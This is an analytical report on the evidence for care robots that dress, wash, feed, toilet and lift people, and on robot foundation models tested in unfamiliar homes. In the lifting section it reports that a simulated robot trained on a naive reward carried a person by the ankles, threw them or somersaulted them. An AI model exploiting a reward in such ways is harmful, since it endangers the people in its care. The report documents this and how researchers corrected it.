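With its correction for arm movement, the policy managed 100% when people moved their arm up and down, side to side or back and forth, or waved. It managed 77% when they used a phone and 50% when they reached out to take an object. Each of these figures comes from about six trials. Without the correction, the policy did slightly better on the vest (93% against 92%) and the shirt (92% against 89%) but much worse on the windbreaker (50% against 83%). Tracking the arm therefore seems to help with at least one garment, but there is too little data to say much more.

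In a further 150 trials, people swung an arm by 20 to 100 centimetres, up to once a second. The method's performance began to decline only with the largest and fastest swings. That is encouraging for restless people, but the trials don't show how the robot would handle a Parkinson's tremor, which is much smaller but typically repeats four to six times a second.

Sun and colleagues set their robot to stop at a tool force of 120 newtons, while Hao and colleagues set theirs to stop at 18. The two headline scores aren't comparable, because a robot that can pull harder before stopping has a better chance of finishing. The higher limit doesn't mean that Sun's robot pulled harder, and volunteers rated it more comfortable than the other methods in the comparison.

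#### Coats and socks

Liu and colleagues used two robot arms to put both sleeves of a coat on a person. The arms hold the coat by the shoulders and draw the first sleeve halfway up the forearm. They then pull on that sleeve to bring the person's arms closer together, guide the second hand into its armhole, and raise both sleeves. This worked on a dummy and then on volunteers who stood or sat. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of volunteers or a success rate, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often.

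Socks fit more tightly and need more care with friction. In *Close-Fitting Dressing Assistance Based on State Estimation of Feet and Garments*, Tsukakoshi, Miyake and colleagues (2025) combined camera images with joint readings and touch sensing, and their robot put socks on ten people whose feet it had not seen before. Their method succeeded more often than two standard methods of learning from demonstrations.

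### What the trials leave out

The sleeve studies also had help that a robot working alone in a home wouldn't have.

| Study | Garment | Tested on | Help before or during the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues | Long-sleeved garments, one sleeve | 12 adults aged 21 to 39 | Garment already in the gripper, arm held out within reach |
| Zhao and colleagues | Vest and tight shirt, one sleeve | Apparently one volunteer | Cuff already over the hand, positions of the arm's joints measured |
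| Sun and colleagues | Vest, shirt and windbreaker, one sleeve | Nine volunteers | Garment already in the gripper, arm kept still until it was in the sleeve |
| Liu and colleagues | Coat, both sleeves | A dummy and volunteers | Body size and properties of the fabric supplied |

Few of these studies involve trousers. *Unfolding the Literature* (2024), a review of robots that handle cloth, lists work on trousers and footwear as well as shirts, and Yamazaki and colleagues published a study of trousers in 2016. But putting trousers on someone who can't stand means rolling the person from side to side or raising their hips, which requires some of the same skills and strength as lifting someone.

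None of the trials above includes underwear. A robot would have to work around the groin, often with an incontinence pad in place. The review mentions research on handling adult nappies, but fitting one to a person is much harder than handling it.

The trials don't include fastenings either. Buttons and zips need two hands and fine finger control, and they sit against the chest or throat. Elastic waistbands would avoid some of these difficulties. *Self-Wearing Adaptive Garments via Soft Robotic Unfurling* (2025) describes a garment that unrolls itself along the body. The M4 criterion would allow special clothes, since installers can bring equipment. Such clothes could make dressing much easier, but only for people willing to give up their own.

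Contracted limbs, whose joints have stiffened in a bent position, are a serious gap in the evidence. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the elbow angle was always between 120 and 151 degrees, where 180 is straight. Some stroke survivors have an elbow stuck at 90 degrees or less, and forcing it open hurts.

People with dementia are also missing from the evidence. The improvised movements in the trial by Hao and colleagues partly simulate how they might move, and the robot still covered 74% of the upper arm. But those volunteers had agreed to be dressed and held out an arm at the start. Better tracking won't solve the problem of dressing someone who doesn't recognise the robot and clamps both arms to their chest.

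The published experiments are also about putting clothes on, but undressing is half of the job in the M4 criterion. Pulling a damp sleeve off a stiff arm can go wrong in ways that putting one on does not.

### How far folding predicts dressing

Folding is plausibly a good guide to dressing, because a robot has to pick a garment out of a pile, find the collar and open it up before it can dress anyone. Dressing studies mostly skip these steps, but folding robots now do much of this in real homes. Combining the two lines of work looks feasible.

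Optimists can also point to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with the designer of a set of tough household tests. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to need force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed them with cameras alone, after enough demonstrations. Dressing might not need force sensing either, and the 88% that Sun and colleagues achieved without it offers some support.

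The comparison by Hao and colleagues points in the other direction. In simulation, they improved the same starting policy once with vision alone and once with vision and force. The vision-only version covered 44% of the upper arm, compared with 64% for the version that also used force. Simulated forces are unreliable, so the size of the gap may differ on real people. A vision-only policy might also catch up with far more data.

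Robots learning to dress people have far less data than robots learning to fold cloth. The 192 attempts that Hao and colleagues collected amount to between three and six hours of dressing, and each volunteer could do only 24 of them in a session of an hour or more. A folding robot can practise all night and learn from its failures, which a robot working on people can't safely do. Better simulation could close much of this gap, so it is one of the more important developments to watch.

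Reliability is the other difference. Dressing someone in underpants, a vest, a shirt, trousers, a cardigan and socks means putting a limb through or into cloth 12 times. Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 89%. If each step succeeded that often, independently and with no second attempts, the robot would complete the outfit about 25% of the time (0.89¹²).

Even the reliability that Sunday reports for folding would not meet the M4 criterion, which allows three call-outs and counts an emergency takeover as one. If a care robot worked three hours a day and needed remote steering for 0.2% of that time, the steering would total about 32 minutes over the 90-day trial, or at least 11 interventions of just under three minutes each.

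Folding is good evidence about one obstacle to M4, the variety of homes and garments, but weak evidence about safe contact with a body. Sunday's trial should probably bring a forecaster's M4 date forward by a year or two at most.

Dressing itself could reach M2 fairly soon. A trial in which a robot puts one loose sleeve on people who need care, with a nurse standing by, would need little technology beyond what Hao and colleagues already had, and could plausibly happen within two or three years. It would also provide the first good evidence on how much performance drops when the person being dressed is frail, stiff or confused.

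## Evidence from washing, toileting, feeding and lifting

Of these four tasks, feeding is the closest to everyday use. Companies already sell feeding arms, and researchers have run them in people's homes for days at a time, which is roughly M3. Robots have washed forearms and lower legs, nearly always on healthy volunteers (M1). One robot has moved a light mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without help (also M1). Published work on toileting seems to go no further than robots rolling a person onto one side, the first step in changing an incontinence pad.

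### Washing

Robots scored higher on washing in older studies than in recent ones, mainly because the older tests were easier. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (Erickson, Clever and colleagues, 2019), a robot wiped blue powder off volunteers' arms with a wet washcloth and removed all the visible powder in seven of eight trials. *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2022) describes a small robot that crawls along the body, which removed 94% of the debris from an arm and 93% from a mannequin's torso. The 2019 robot cleaned only the top of the limb, and neither robot had to rinse off soap or dry anyone.

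#### Reaching the underside of a limb

In *SkinGrip*, Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2024) gave a mobile robot two soft fingers that curl round an arm or leg. Electrodes on the fingers store more charge as skin comes near, so the robot can measure how closely the fingers fit, even through foam and a washcloth. Motors tighten the fingers until the readings reach a level the volunteer finds comfortable. The robot then slides the fingers along the limb at 4 centimetres a second, turns them by 60 degrees and slides them back.

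The SkinGrip team tested its washing tool on the arms and legs of twelve able-bodied adults, who lay on a hospital bed with a holder keeping the limb clear of the mattress. The team put three rings of shaving cream round the limb and photographed it from above, the side and below, before and after washing. In 96 trials, half of them with a flat rigid tool for comparison, SkinGrip removed 88.8% of the cream from arms and 81.4% from legs, while the flat tool removed 63.4% and 55.4%. The flat tool did worst on the underside of the limb, removing only 38.7% from arms and 34.7% from legs, although it made three passes to SkinGrip's two.

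Shaving cream sits on top of the skin, so this test measures reach more than scrubbing. The average also doesn't show where the missed patches are. If a robot misses the same spot behind the elbow every morning, the skin there will suffer even if the average is good. The leg trials covered only the area from ankle to knee. Someone also had to place each limb in its holder first, which is a good part of the work when the person can't move it.

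#### Telling soap from water

The bathing robot in *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) uses a thermal camera as well as a colour one, because a thin film of water barely shows in a colour photograph but differs in temperature from the skin. A neural network sorts every pixel into background, dry skin, water or soap. The robot washes where it finds dry skin, rinses where it finds soap and dries where it finds water. It washes and rinses with long strokes but pats the skin dry, which is gentler. A sponge mounted on springs evens out the pressure.

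To train the network, the team painted a nursing mannequin's arm in six skin tones, warmed it to body temperature with an electric blanket, and photographed it dry, wet and soapy. They added pictures of real arms. They scored the network by overlap, meaning the area that both the network and a human labeller marked as water, divided by the area that either marked. Overlap was 75% with colour images alone, 79% with thermal images added, and 89% when the network was trained first on coarse thermal images and then on sharper ones. The water in the mannequin pictures was about 20°C, much colder than most people would accept for a wash. Warm water would probably be harder to detect because it is closer to skin temperature.

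Madan and colleagues then tried the robot on 12 people's forearms. Eleven had no mobility limitations and an average age of 24. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the full sequence of washing, rinsing and drying at 4.83 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. The team didn't measure how clean or dry the arms were.

The most informative participant had multiple sclerosis and lay with the forearm turned palm down, a position the team had not prepared the robot for. The robot still completed all three steps, but the participant said their main discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. They also wanted the robot to clean between fingers and toes. The robot plans its strokes from a photograph of the arm and doesn't update them as it moves, so it can't follow a tremor.

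SkinGrip can reach the underside of a limb but can't distinguish wet skin from dry, while RABBIT can distinguish them but can't reach the underside. Combining the two seems to be an ordinary engineering task, although SkinGrip's electrodes tolerate only mild moisture.

#### Moving the body while washing it

In *Manip4Care* (2025), a robot moves the person's arm and wipes it, for up to ten rounds. A run counted as a success if both moving and wiping finished within a minute. When the arm stayed still, coverage was low because the wiping robot often couldn't reach its target, even from positions close to the arm.

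Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded clinicians washing volunteers. Each clinician wore gloves with 65 pressure pads per hand. When they used both hands, the hand steadying the body usually pressed much harder than the wiping hand. A washing robot might therefore do best with one strong, simple arm and one light, dexterous one. The volunteers moved a great deal, although they were young, healthy and sitting down.

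The team then had a soft robot hand wash a mannequin's back by copying a clinician's movements at one-twentieth of the original speed. The recordings averaged about 17 seconds, so a typical one would take nearly six minutes at that pace. When the hand simply replayed the movements, it pressed hard enough to shake the mannequin. Pressure feedback mostly fixed that. However, the controller was set to reach a total pressure across the hand, and sometimes the fingers curled under and couldn't produce it, so the controller pushed harder into the body. The team added a time limit to stop this.

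Lakshmipathy and colleagues think the system is not ready for use on people, mainly because no existing software tracks a moving person's pose and shape quickly enough to guide the hand.

Washing is at M1 for arms, lower legs and a mannequin's back, and results from one participant bring it slightly into M2. A supervised trial in which a robot washes disabled people's arms and legs could happen within a few years. M4 also requires washing the face, groin, skin folds and feet, which the robot results so far hardly cover.

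#### Showers and washing capsules

Some developers have built the robot into the bathroom. I-SUPPORT, a European research project, combined a motorised chair that helps the user sit down and stand up with a soft robotic arm for washing. According to *A robotic shower system*, the user controls it by speech, gestures or remote control. Werner and colleagues published studies of it with older adults in 2020 and 2022, so the evidence for M2 is stronger for assisted showering than for bed bathing. However, *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities* points out that large robots are difficult to use in ordinary bathrooms because of space, installation, privacy and cost, and suggests a robotic showerhead as a smaller alternative for people who can do part of the washing themselves.

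Washing capsules avoid most of the perception problem because water and bubbles reach the underside of an arm without the machine having to find it. The Japanese company Science showed such a capsule at Expo 2025 in Osaka. But someone still has to undress the person and get them in and out, so much of the difficulty would shift to lifting and dressing.

### Toileting

Robots have managed the rolling involved in changing a pad in bed. The full task is to roll the person, unfasten the old pad and pull it out, clean and dry the skin, lay a fresh pad, roll the person back and fasten the new pad.

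In February 2025, AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid built at Waseda University in Tokyo, put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, according to Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025). Shigeki Sugano, who led the project, explains the method in *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット*, the final report on its first phase. A depth camera estimates the person's proportions, and the software plans a path for the hands. The robot turns the knee first because this reduces the force needed to roll the body. The team tried this on several mannequins and on healthy adults, and compared the planned path with the way older people were turned in a care home.

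There is almost no research on the rest of the job. The clinicians' recordings don't help because they leave out the pelvis. But a lack of attempts is weaker evidence of difficulty than repeated failures would be. A laboratory could practise pad changes on a mannequin with artificial mess, and the first serious efforts might progress quickly. Even so, the problem is hard because the robot has to handle thin, sticky material as well as clean the skin.

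In the project's next phase, researchers aim to have a robot change incontinence pads by 2030, according to 凤凰网. The published target for the wider programme is more cautious. *目標3* (2026), from JST, the government agency that funds the work, sets a target of a prototype by 2030 that can complete specific tasks at specific sites with human support, well enough to attract private investment. JST chose the new AIREC project, now led by Tetsuya Ogata, in May 2026, which leaves about four years. A pad change on a mannequin by 2030 seems more likely than not. A trial with care-home residents by then seems less likely, and either would still be a long way from a robot changing pads in a home with no carer present.

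Companies have made larger claims. Zuowei, a Shenzhen firm, says its Tianshu and Tianji humanoids can help with toileting, bathing, feeding, lifting, walking and dressing. 凤凰网 reports that care homes and community centres are trying similar products, but gives no figures for what the machines do without staff. The pilots show that institutions are interested, but they provide little evidence of what the robots can do.

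Toilet seats that wash the user with a jet of water and dry them with warm air could remove some of the difficulty of toileting. They have been on sale for decades, and an installer can fit one in an hour or two. If a robot could lift someone onto the toilet, the seat would do most of the cleaning. The robot would still have to manage the person's clothes, keep them from sliding and check that they were clean. A seat would not help a person who uses pads at night or can't sit up.

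### Feeding

A feeding arm stands on a table or a wheelchair, picks up food, brings it to the person's mouth and waits. Obi, a commercial model, scoops along a fixed path and can't spear food with a fork. This works while the bowl is full, but the scoop can miss the last few peas if they have rolled out of its path.

One way to compensate is a better spoon. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) describes a utensil based on kirigami, the craft of cutting and folding paper, whose cut sheet curls round the food. Residents of The Virginia Home, a care facility, used it on an Obi and compared it with an ordinary spoon. In this very small M2 trial, four men took part in each of two sessions, supervised by the home's leading occupational therapist. All depended on a carer for their daily meals, and most were quadriplegic, or paralysed in all four limbs.

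Other teams have tested feeding robots in homes. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reviews two of these projects. In one, a robot operated in homes, offices and cafeterias. In the other, the developers of FEAST consulted 21 people with disabilities, then ran the system for five days in the homes of two community researchers. Users could invent their own gestures to control it. Users have generally found feeding robots safe and comfortable, but cost, complexity and limited adaptability still limit the robots' use. No single system yet handles both meals in company and the preferences of very different users.

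Feeding is ahead because the forces are small, the robot can stay in one place, the mouth is in full view, and a failed scoop wastes only a few seconds. It also helps that many people in these trials have paralysis but a clear mind, so they can open their mouths on cue and tell the robot to stop.

People with dementia may hold food in their mouths, forget to swallow, or turn away halfway through a bite. These trials offer little evidence about this group, although the M4 criterion requires both participants who need feeding and participants with dementia.

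Choking makes the last step to M4 larger than it looks, because during a supervised trial someone in the room can help if the person chokes. The Japanese care technologies covered by 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]* include AI that watches a person swallow. Such a system could slow the arm down or call for help, but it couldn't clear an airway. With nobody else in the home, the robot would have to be very good at preventing choking or able to give first aid.

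The home trials are also too short to show how often things go wrong. If a meal takes 40 mouthfuls, three meals a day for 90 days come to 10,800 mouthfuls. Even if feeding used up all three call-outs that the M4 criterion allows, the robot could need a human for at most one mouthful in 3,600. Two people eating every meal with a robot for five days would eat only about 1,200 mouthfuls between them.

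Feeding has reached M3 for alert people with paralysis. For people who can't take part in the process, it has hardly reached M2.

### Lifting

Japanese care staff lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网, and lifting is the most tiring part of the job. In a survey that *Smart Nursing Wheelchairs* cites, 47% of 1,163 carers reported strain injuries from their work. This is why Japanese robotics laboratories tried early on to build robots that lift patients.

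#### RIBA and its successors

RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, developed a robot called RIBA around 2008, with padded arms and a bear's face meant to put patients at ease. In 2011 RIBA-II earned a Guinness World Record as the first robot prototype able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. RIKEN gave the robot's lifting limit as 80 kilograms. Siegel reported on the website Robohub that a later model, ROBEAR, could lift a patient into a wheelchair or support someone who could stand with help.

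凤凰网 describes the 2011 lift as independent, which is doubtful because the Japanese lifting robots of the period needed a carer's help. According to Miller and colleagues, the robots followed a preset path, and the carer adjusted the movement for each person's height.

#### How AIREC learned to lift

AIREC is a wheeled robot with 35 degrees of freedom. Miller and colleagues trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning. The obvious approach is to reward the robot for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair, but this also rewards dangerous ways of moving them. The team ran this basic version five times on the harder of two lifting tasks. In one run the robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, in two it threw them into the air, and in another it spun them through a full somersault. The remaining run succeeded.

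The team's remedy, which they call structured reinforcement learning, adds three hints to the reward.

The first hint tells the robot which parts of itself belong near which parts of the person. The team paired eight points on the robot with points on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. For each pair a distance d apart, the robot earns

1 − tanh(d/k)

This is close to 1 when the points almost touch and falls towards 0 as they separate. The constant k sets how fast it falls. The robot's score for this part is the average over all the pairs.

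The second hint stops the throwing. It is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward for moving the person:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/s))

Here d is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands or forearms and the points they should be near, and s sets how sharply σ falls as d grows. While the robot holds the person close, σ is near 1. If the person leaves its arms, σ drops towards 0 and the robot gets almost no reward for moving the person.

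The third hint is a rough route, a curve of 100 points from the bed to the wheelchair. The robot earns reward for bringing the person within 25 centimetres of each point in order. It may leave the route later if it finds a better one. In total,

reward = closeness + σ × route + task

where the task term pays for placing the person accurately and penalises losing balance. The hints supplied only about 5% to 10% of the final score, but they changed the result completely. The robot carried the person in much the same way in all five runs of both tasks. Training took about an hour on one consumer graphics card, which simulated 2,048 rooms at once.

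In simulation, the trained robots also completed most lifts for bodies from 115 to 180 centimetres tall, and handled weights from 11 to 33 kilograms. Adding random shoves to the person's chest during training taught the robots to hold the person more tightly, which is encouraging for patients with spasms.

#### What happened on the real robot

The physical robot did much less than the simulated one. It only replayed the simulated movements on the 15-kilogram mannequin, at a third of the intended speed, and the team gives no success rate. They loosely wrapped the mannequin's wrists and knees together and lined the furniture up with the simulation. Because the robot wasn't reacting to what it sensed, the demonstration did not test the ability to adapt that made the simulated results impressive.

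Even with a light mannequin, the robot's joints often came close to their limits and triggered safety stops as it lowered the mannequin into the wheelchair, and the team couldn't fix this. The low seat of a standard wheelchair made the task harder because the robot had to compromise between a secure grip and its own balance.

The shortage of strength is probably smaller than it sounds. The estimate of 375 newton-metres per shoulder for holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away seems to put the person's whole weight on each shoulder, since (50 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 375, where 25 kilograms is the arm's weight and 10 approximates gravity. If both arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need (25 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 250, not far above AIREC's rated 220. This fits better with the team's estimate that the robot can carry about 35 kilograms. For a 90-kilogram person, each shoulder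 would need 350. These are minimum figures, because the arm under the back would take more than half the weight.

Stronger hardware is on the way. Sugano's final report describes a hydraulic upper body that has lifted 30 kilograms with two arms and is designed to lift more than 80. Miller and colleagues regard motor strength as an engineering problem and safety as the deeper one, because nobody can guarantee that a neural network won't respond to a small change in the situation with a dangerous movement. They also think a robot needs touch sensing over its whole body before it can work with people.

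The team also asked an expert to lift the mannequin by teleoperation, using a high-quality control rig. The expert couldn't do it reliably because the mannequin slipped faster than they could respond. An operator in another building would have the same trouble, plus a network delay. Remote staff may well help with feeding or washing, but robots will probably have to lift people without them.

#### Why 15 years separate the two demonstrations

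| | RIBA-II, 2011 | AIREC, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifted | People | A 15-kilogram mannequin |
| Help during the lift | A carer lifted the legs and adjusted for height | None |
| Source of the movement | A preset path | A path learned in simulation, then replayed |

RIKEN's robot was strong enough to handle an adult, but it needed a carer beside it. Waseda's robot works alone but is too weak to handle an adult. A robot that was strong enough and worked alone would be an advance on both, but nobody has shown one.

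The delay was partly technical, because AIREC's method depends on simulating thousands of rooms full of colliding bodies at once, and physics simulators only became fast and cheap enough to do that in the 2020s.

The larger reason is probably economic. RIBA spared the carer's back but saved very little of their time, because they still had to be there. The same is true of a hoist, which costs much less and which care homes already own. There was little reason to spend heavily on a better RIBA unless it could work without the carer, and the technology of 2011 didn't allow that. Japan's care homes have also been slow to adopt most kinds of devices.

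Gaps in safety standards are a further obstacle. Sugano's team reviewed the existing standards for a robot that leads older people by the hand and found that the standards barely cover physical contact, elderly users or the operation of medical equipment. A company wanting to sell a lifting robot would first have to help write the rules.

The 15-year gap may reflect a lack of effort, and effort is now increasing, so the next step need not take another 15 years. But some of what is missing has been missing throughout. RIKEN's researchers published work on touch sensors for RI-MAN, RIBA's predecessor, in 2008, and in 2026 Miller and colleagues still list whole-body touch as something to add. Progress is therefore likely to be faster on planning and strength than on safe contact.

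#### Hoists and the sling

If a powered hoist bears the weight, the robot's main jobs are rolling the person and fitting the sling. There seems to be no published demonstration of a robot fitting a sling to a person, although AIREC can already roll healthy adults and robots have become good at handling loose cloth. CART-MPC, a 2025 system cited in *PrioriTouch* (2025), makes some progress toward this by coordinating several assistive devices during a lift.

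This is probably the shorter route to M4. Rolling someone safely in bed would also help with changing pads and putting on trousers, so a trial of robotic rolling with frail people would be more useful to a forecaster than another demonstration of a robot lifting a mannequin in its arms.

#### The developers' own timetable

Sugano's slides from the project's first phase, *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, set a target of 2030 for a robot that gives bed baths and helps people walk, working alongside humans. Semi-autonomous care should follow by 2040, and full autonomy after 2050. Full autonomy here includes invasive medical procedures, so M4 would fall between the 2040 and 2050 targets. According to ABS-CBN's *Aging Japan turns to AI robots to care for older people*, Sugano has also described today's robots as still premature for physically supporting people.

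The slides predate much of the recent progress in robot learning, so their later dates may be too cautious, but the project's record so far suggests they may be too optimistic. The project's goals for 2025, its fifth year, included helping with feeding and moving people into wheelchairs. The final report describes AIREC rolling people over, helping them sit up and putting on their socks. The wheelchair lift followed in November 2026, with a mannequin.

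## Evidence from general-purpose robot models in unfamiliar homes

Robots that wash arms, pull on sleeves or lift mannequins have mostly been built for one job each. The best-funded robotics companies are developing foundation models for a wider range of tasks. By late 2026, robots running these models could make beds and fold towels in unfamiliar homes, though almost half the attempts failed in the largest published test. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a model on bodily care, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from its performance on household chores.

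### From images to movements

The most common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, which can tell a duvet from a towel before any robot training. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it learns to link what the cameras showed to what the robot did next. Finally, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the target task.

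According to Rivière and Denain, other companies pretrain differently. 1X starts from a model that generates video, SkildAI from simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist from a large collection of real robot recordings. The case for video is that a network must have learned something about how objects move if it can predict the next few seconds of a scene. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes drawbacks of both video and vision-language pretraining. Fine-tuning a vision-language model to produce movements may weaken its general understanding, while a video model still needs robot data to connect its predicted images to motor commands.

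Pretraining seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted pretrained model with models each trained on one task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

Training can continue after the model has learned from demonstrations. When the robot makes a mistake, an operator can take over and correct it, and the correction becomes a new training example. The robot's own attempts, both successful and failed, are also useful if the model has some way to tell them apart.

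### How π0.7 works

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a good model to examine in detail because Ai, Amin and colleagues describe most of its parts in *π0.7*. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. About 4 billion belong to a vision-language model from Google, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the robot's movements.

The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six images per camera taken a second apart, so it has a few seconds of memory. It also receives the joint positions and a text prompt that gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), a speed, a quality score and a mistake label.

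Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average of

log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

Here a_{t:t+H} is the next stretch of recorded movement commands, o_{t−T:t} contains the recent images and joint positions, and C_t is the prompt. Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the prompt and what the robot sensed.

The quality scores let the team train on clumsy and failed attempts. A model trained on good and bad attempts without labels tends to blend them, so the team had people score recordings from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. At run time, the team always asks the model for quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model trained with labels but could make the model trained without labels worse. Such labels would help with care, where awkward and abandoned attempts would probably make up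 a large share of any dataset.

The action expert chooses movements using flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion policy that Sun and colleagues used for dressing. It produces 50 commands at a time, refining them in five steps. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, these cover one second of movement. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, then plans again from new images. A second network can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which helps the robot follow unusual instructions.

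This timing suits handling a towel better than touching a person. If someone flinches just after the cameras take an image, the robot may follow its old plan for another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it starts a new one, and the training allows for up to 0.24 seconds of computing delay on top. In the worst case, the old plan continues for between half and three-quarters of a second, during which a hand moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 5 to 7 centimetres. A care robot would need a faster routine that reacts to force or movement between plans, which engineers could add much as Sun and colleagues did.

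Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed many more of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. It also folded shirts with a pair of large, heavy arms for which its developer had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also trying the task with those arms for the first time.

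Coaching is probably the most interesting result for care. π0.7 fails when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the task is long and its robot data contains no example of it. But a person can talk it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The team then used the coaching instructions to train a second policy that prompts the robot, and the robot did about as well without the coach. A carer might one day use the same method to explain how a particular woman likes to be helped out of a cardigan, but this would only work if the robot could already do each step safely.

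The model also wiped headphones and a ruler with a cloth, although the company had collected no robot data for that task. Of these tests, this came closest to washing someone, but the two tasks are still very different, partly because a person can have sore patches.

### Homes the robot has never seen

When Physical Intelligence released *π0.5* (2025), it argued that generalisation was the biggest challenge in robotics and that feats of agility mattered less. The model's training data came from about 104 homes. In new homes the robot put clothes in laundry baskets, put objects away and made beds, and it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, according to Rivière and Denain. That suggests about a hundred homes cover much of the variation that matters for simple tidying. However, the robot often needed more than one try.

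In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated tidying a bedroom as "validated in lab" and cleaning a kitchen one grade lower. Figure's robot could load plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher and add the detergent, but it couldn't handle forks and knives, and Figure had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

#### Figure's 30 homes

The largest published test is Figure's September 2026 trial of its Helix 2.5 model, which scored 56% across 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results for each chore:

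| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in the right place, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

Figure gave no partial credit, so these scores understate how reliable the individual movements were. If the robot's success with each of 14 toys was independent of the others, a 40% chance of succeeding with all of them would imply about 94% per toy (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4). The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel. The whole-task score is more relevant to care, since a person who is three-quarters dressed still needs someone to come and help.

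A robot failed if it ran out of time or if a human intervened for safety. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, AI models and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the three chores. The robots had already practised these chores elsewhere, so the test shows existing skills working in new places but does not show whether the robots could learn a new chore on arrival.

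Figure also tested a version of the model with the same design and chore data but no pretraining on human behaviour. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) also reports that this version succeeded in only 9% of attempts. This comparison is the best evidence so far that broad pretraining helps robots in unfamiliar homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of the previous model, Helix 02, with half as much chore data. Helix 02 had needed training data from the place where it worked.

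Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, another rival robotics founder, argued that a system failing 44% of the time does not generalise at all. Ensslen's standard is too strict as a measure of progress, since a robot that makes most beds in unfamiliar bedrooms does something earlier robots could not. But it is closer to the right standard for M4, which allows three call-outs in 90 days.

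The homes may also have been easy to work in. 极客公园's reporter thought they looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A flat where a disabled person has lived for forty years probably has less clear floor space and more clutter. Figure's result and Sunday's folding trial both concern the same obstacle, the variety of homes, so a forecaster who has already moved the M4 date for one should not move it by the same amount again for the other.

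#### Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence in late 2026

Google DeepMind released two robot models within four months. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, though its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the November model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. The pace is impressive, but a developer's description of its own model is weaker evidence than a count of successes in unfamiliar homes.

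In October Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to other developers, who can upload their own data and fine-tune on the company's computers. According to the company's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), adapting such models otherwise takes computing infrastructure and complex data pipelines. This could matter for care, because a university group with a few hundred dressing demonstrations could now start from a strong model. The company had no revenue when it was in talks about a valuation of around $20 billion, and it conceded that real-world applications "are not easy" (Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

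Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The 88% failure rate that Ticong (2026) cites from Stanford's AI Index in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* is twice the rate that the company Figure reported five months later.

### How much more data would help

Figure collects video of people to make up for the shortage of robot recordings. According to its *Introducing Index*, contributors in 108 countries use a phone app to record themselves doing everyday tasks, and the company was receiving 30 minutes of video every second. Each 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different places. By September the rate had reached about 35 minutes a second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. A partnership with the property company Brookfield also gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*.

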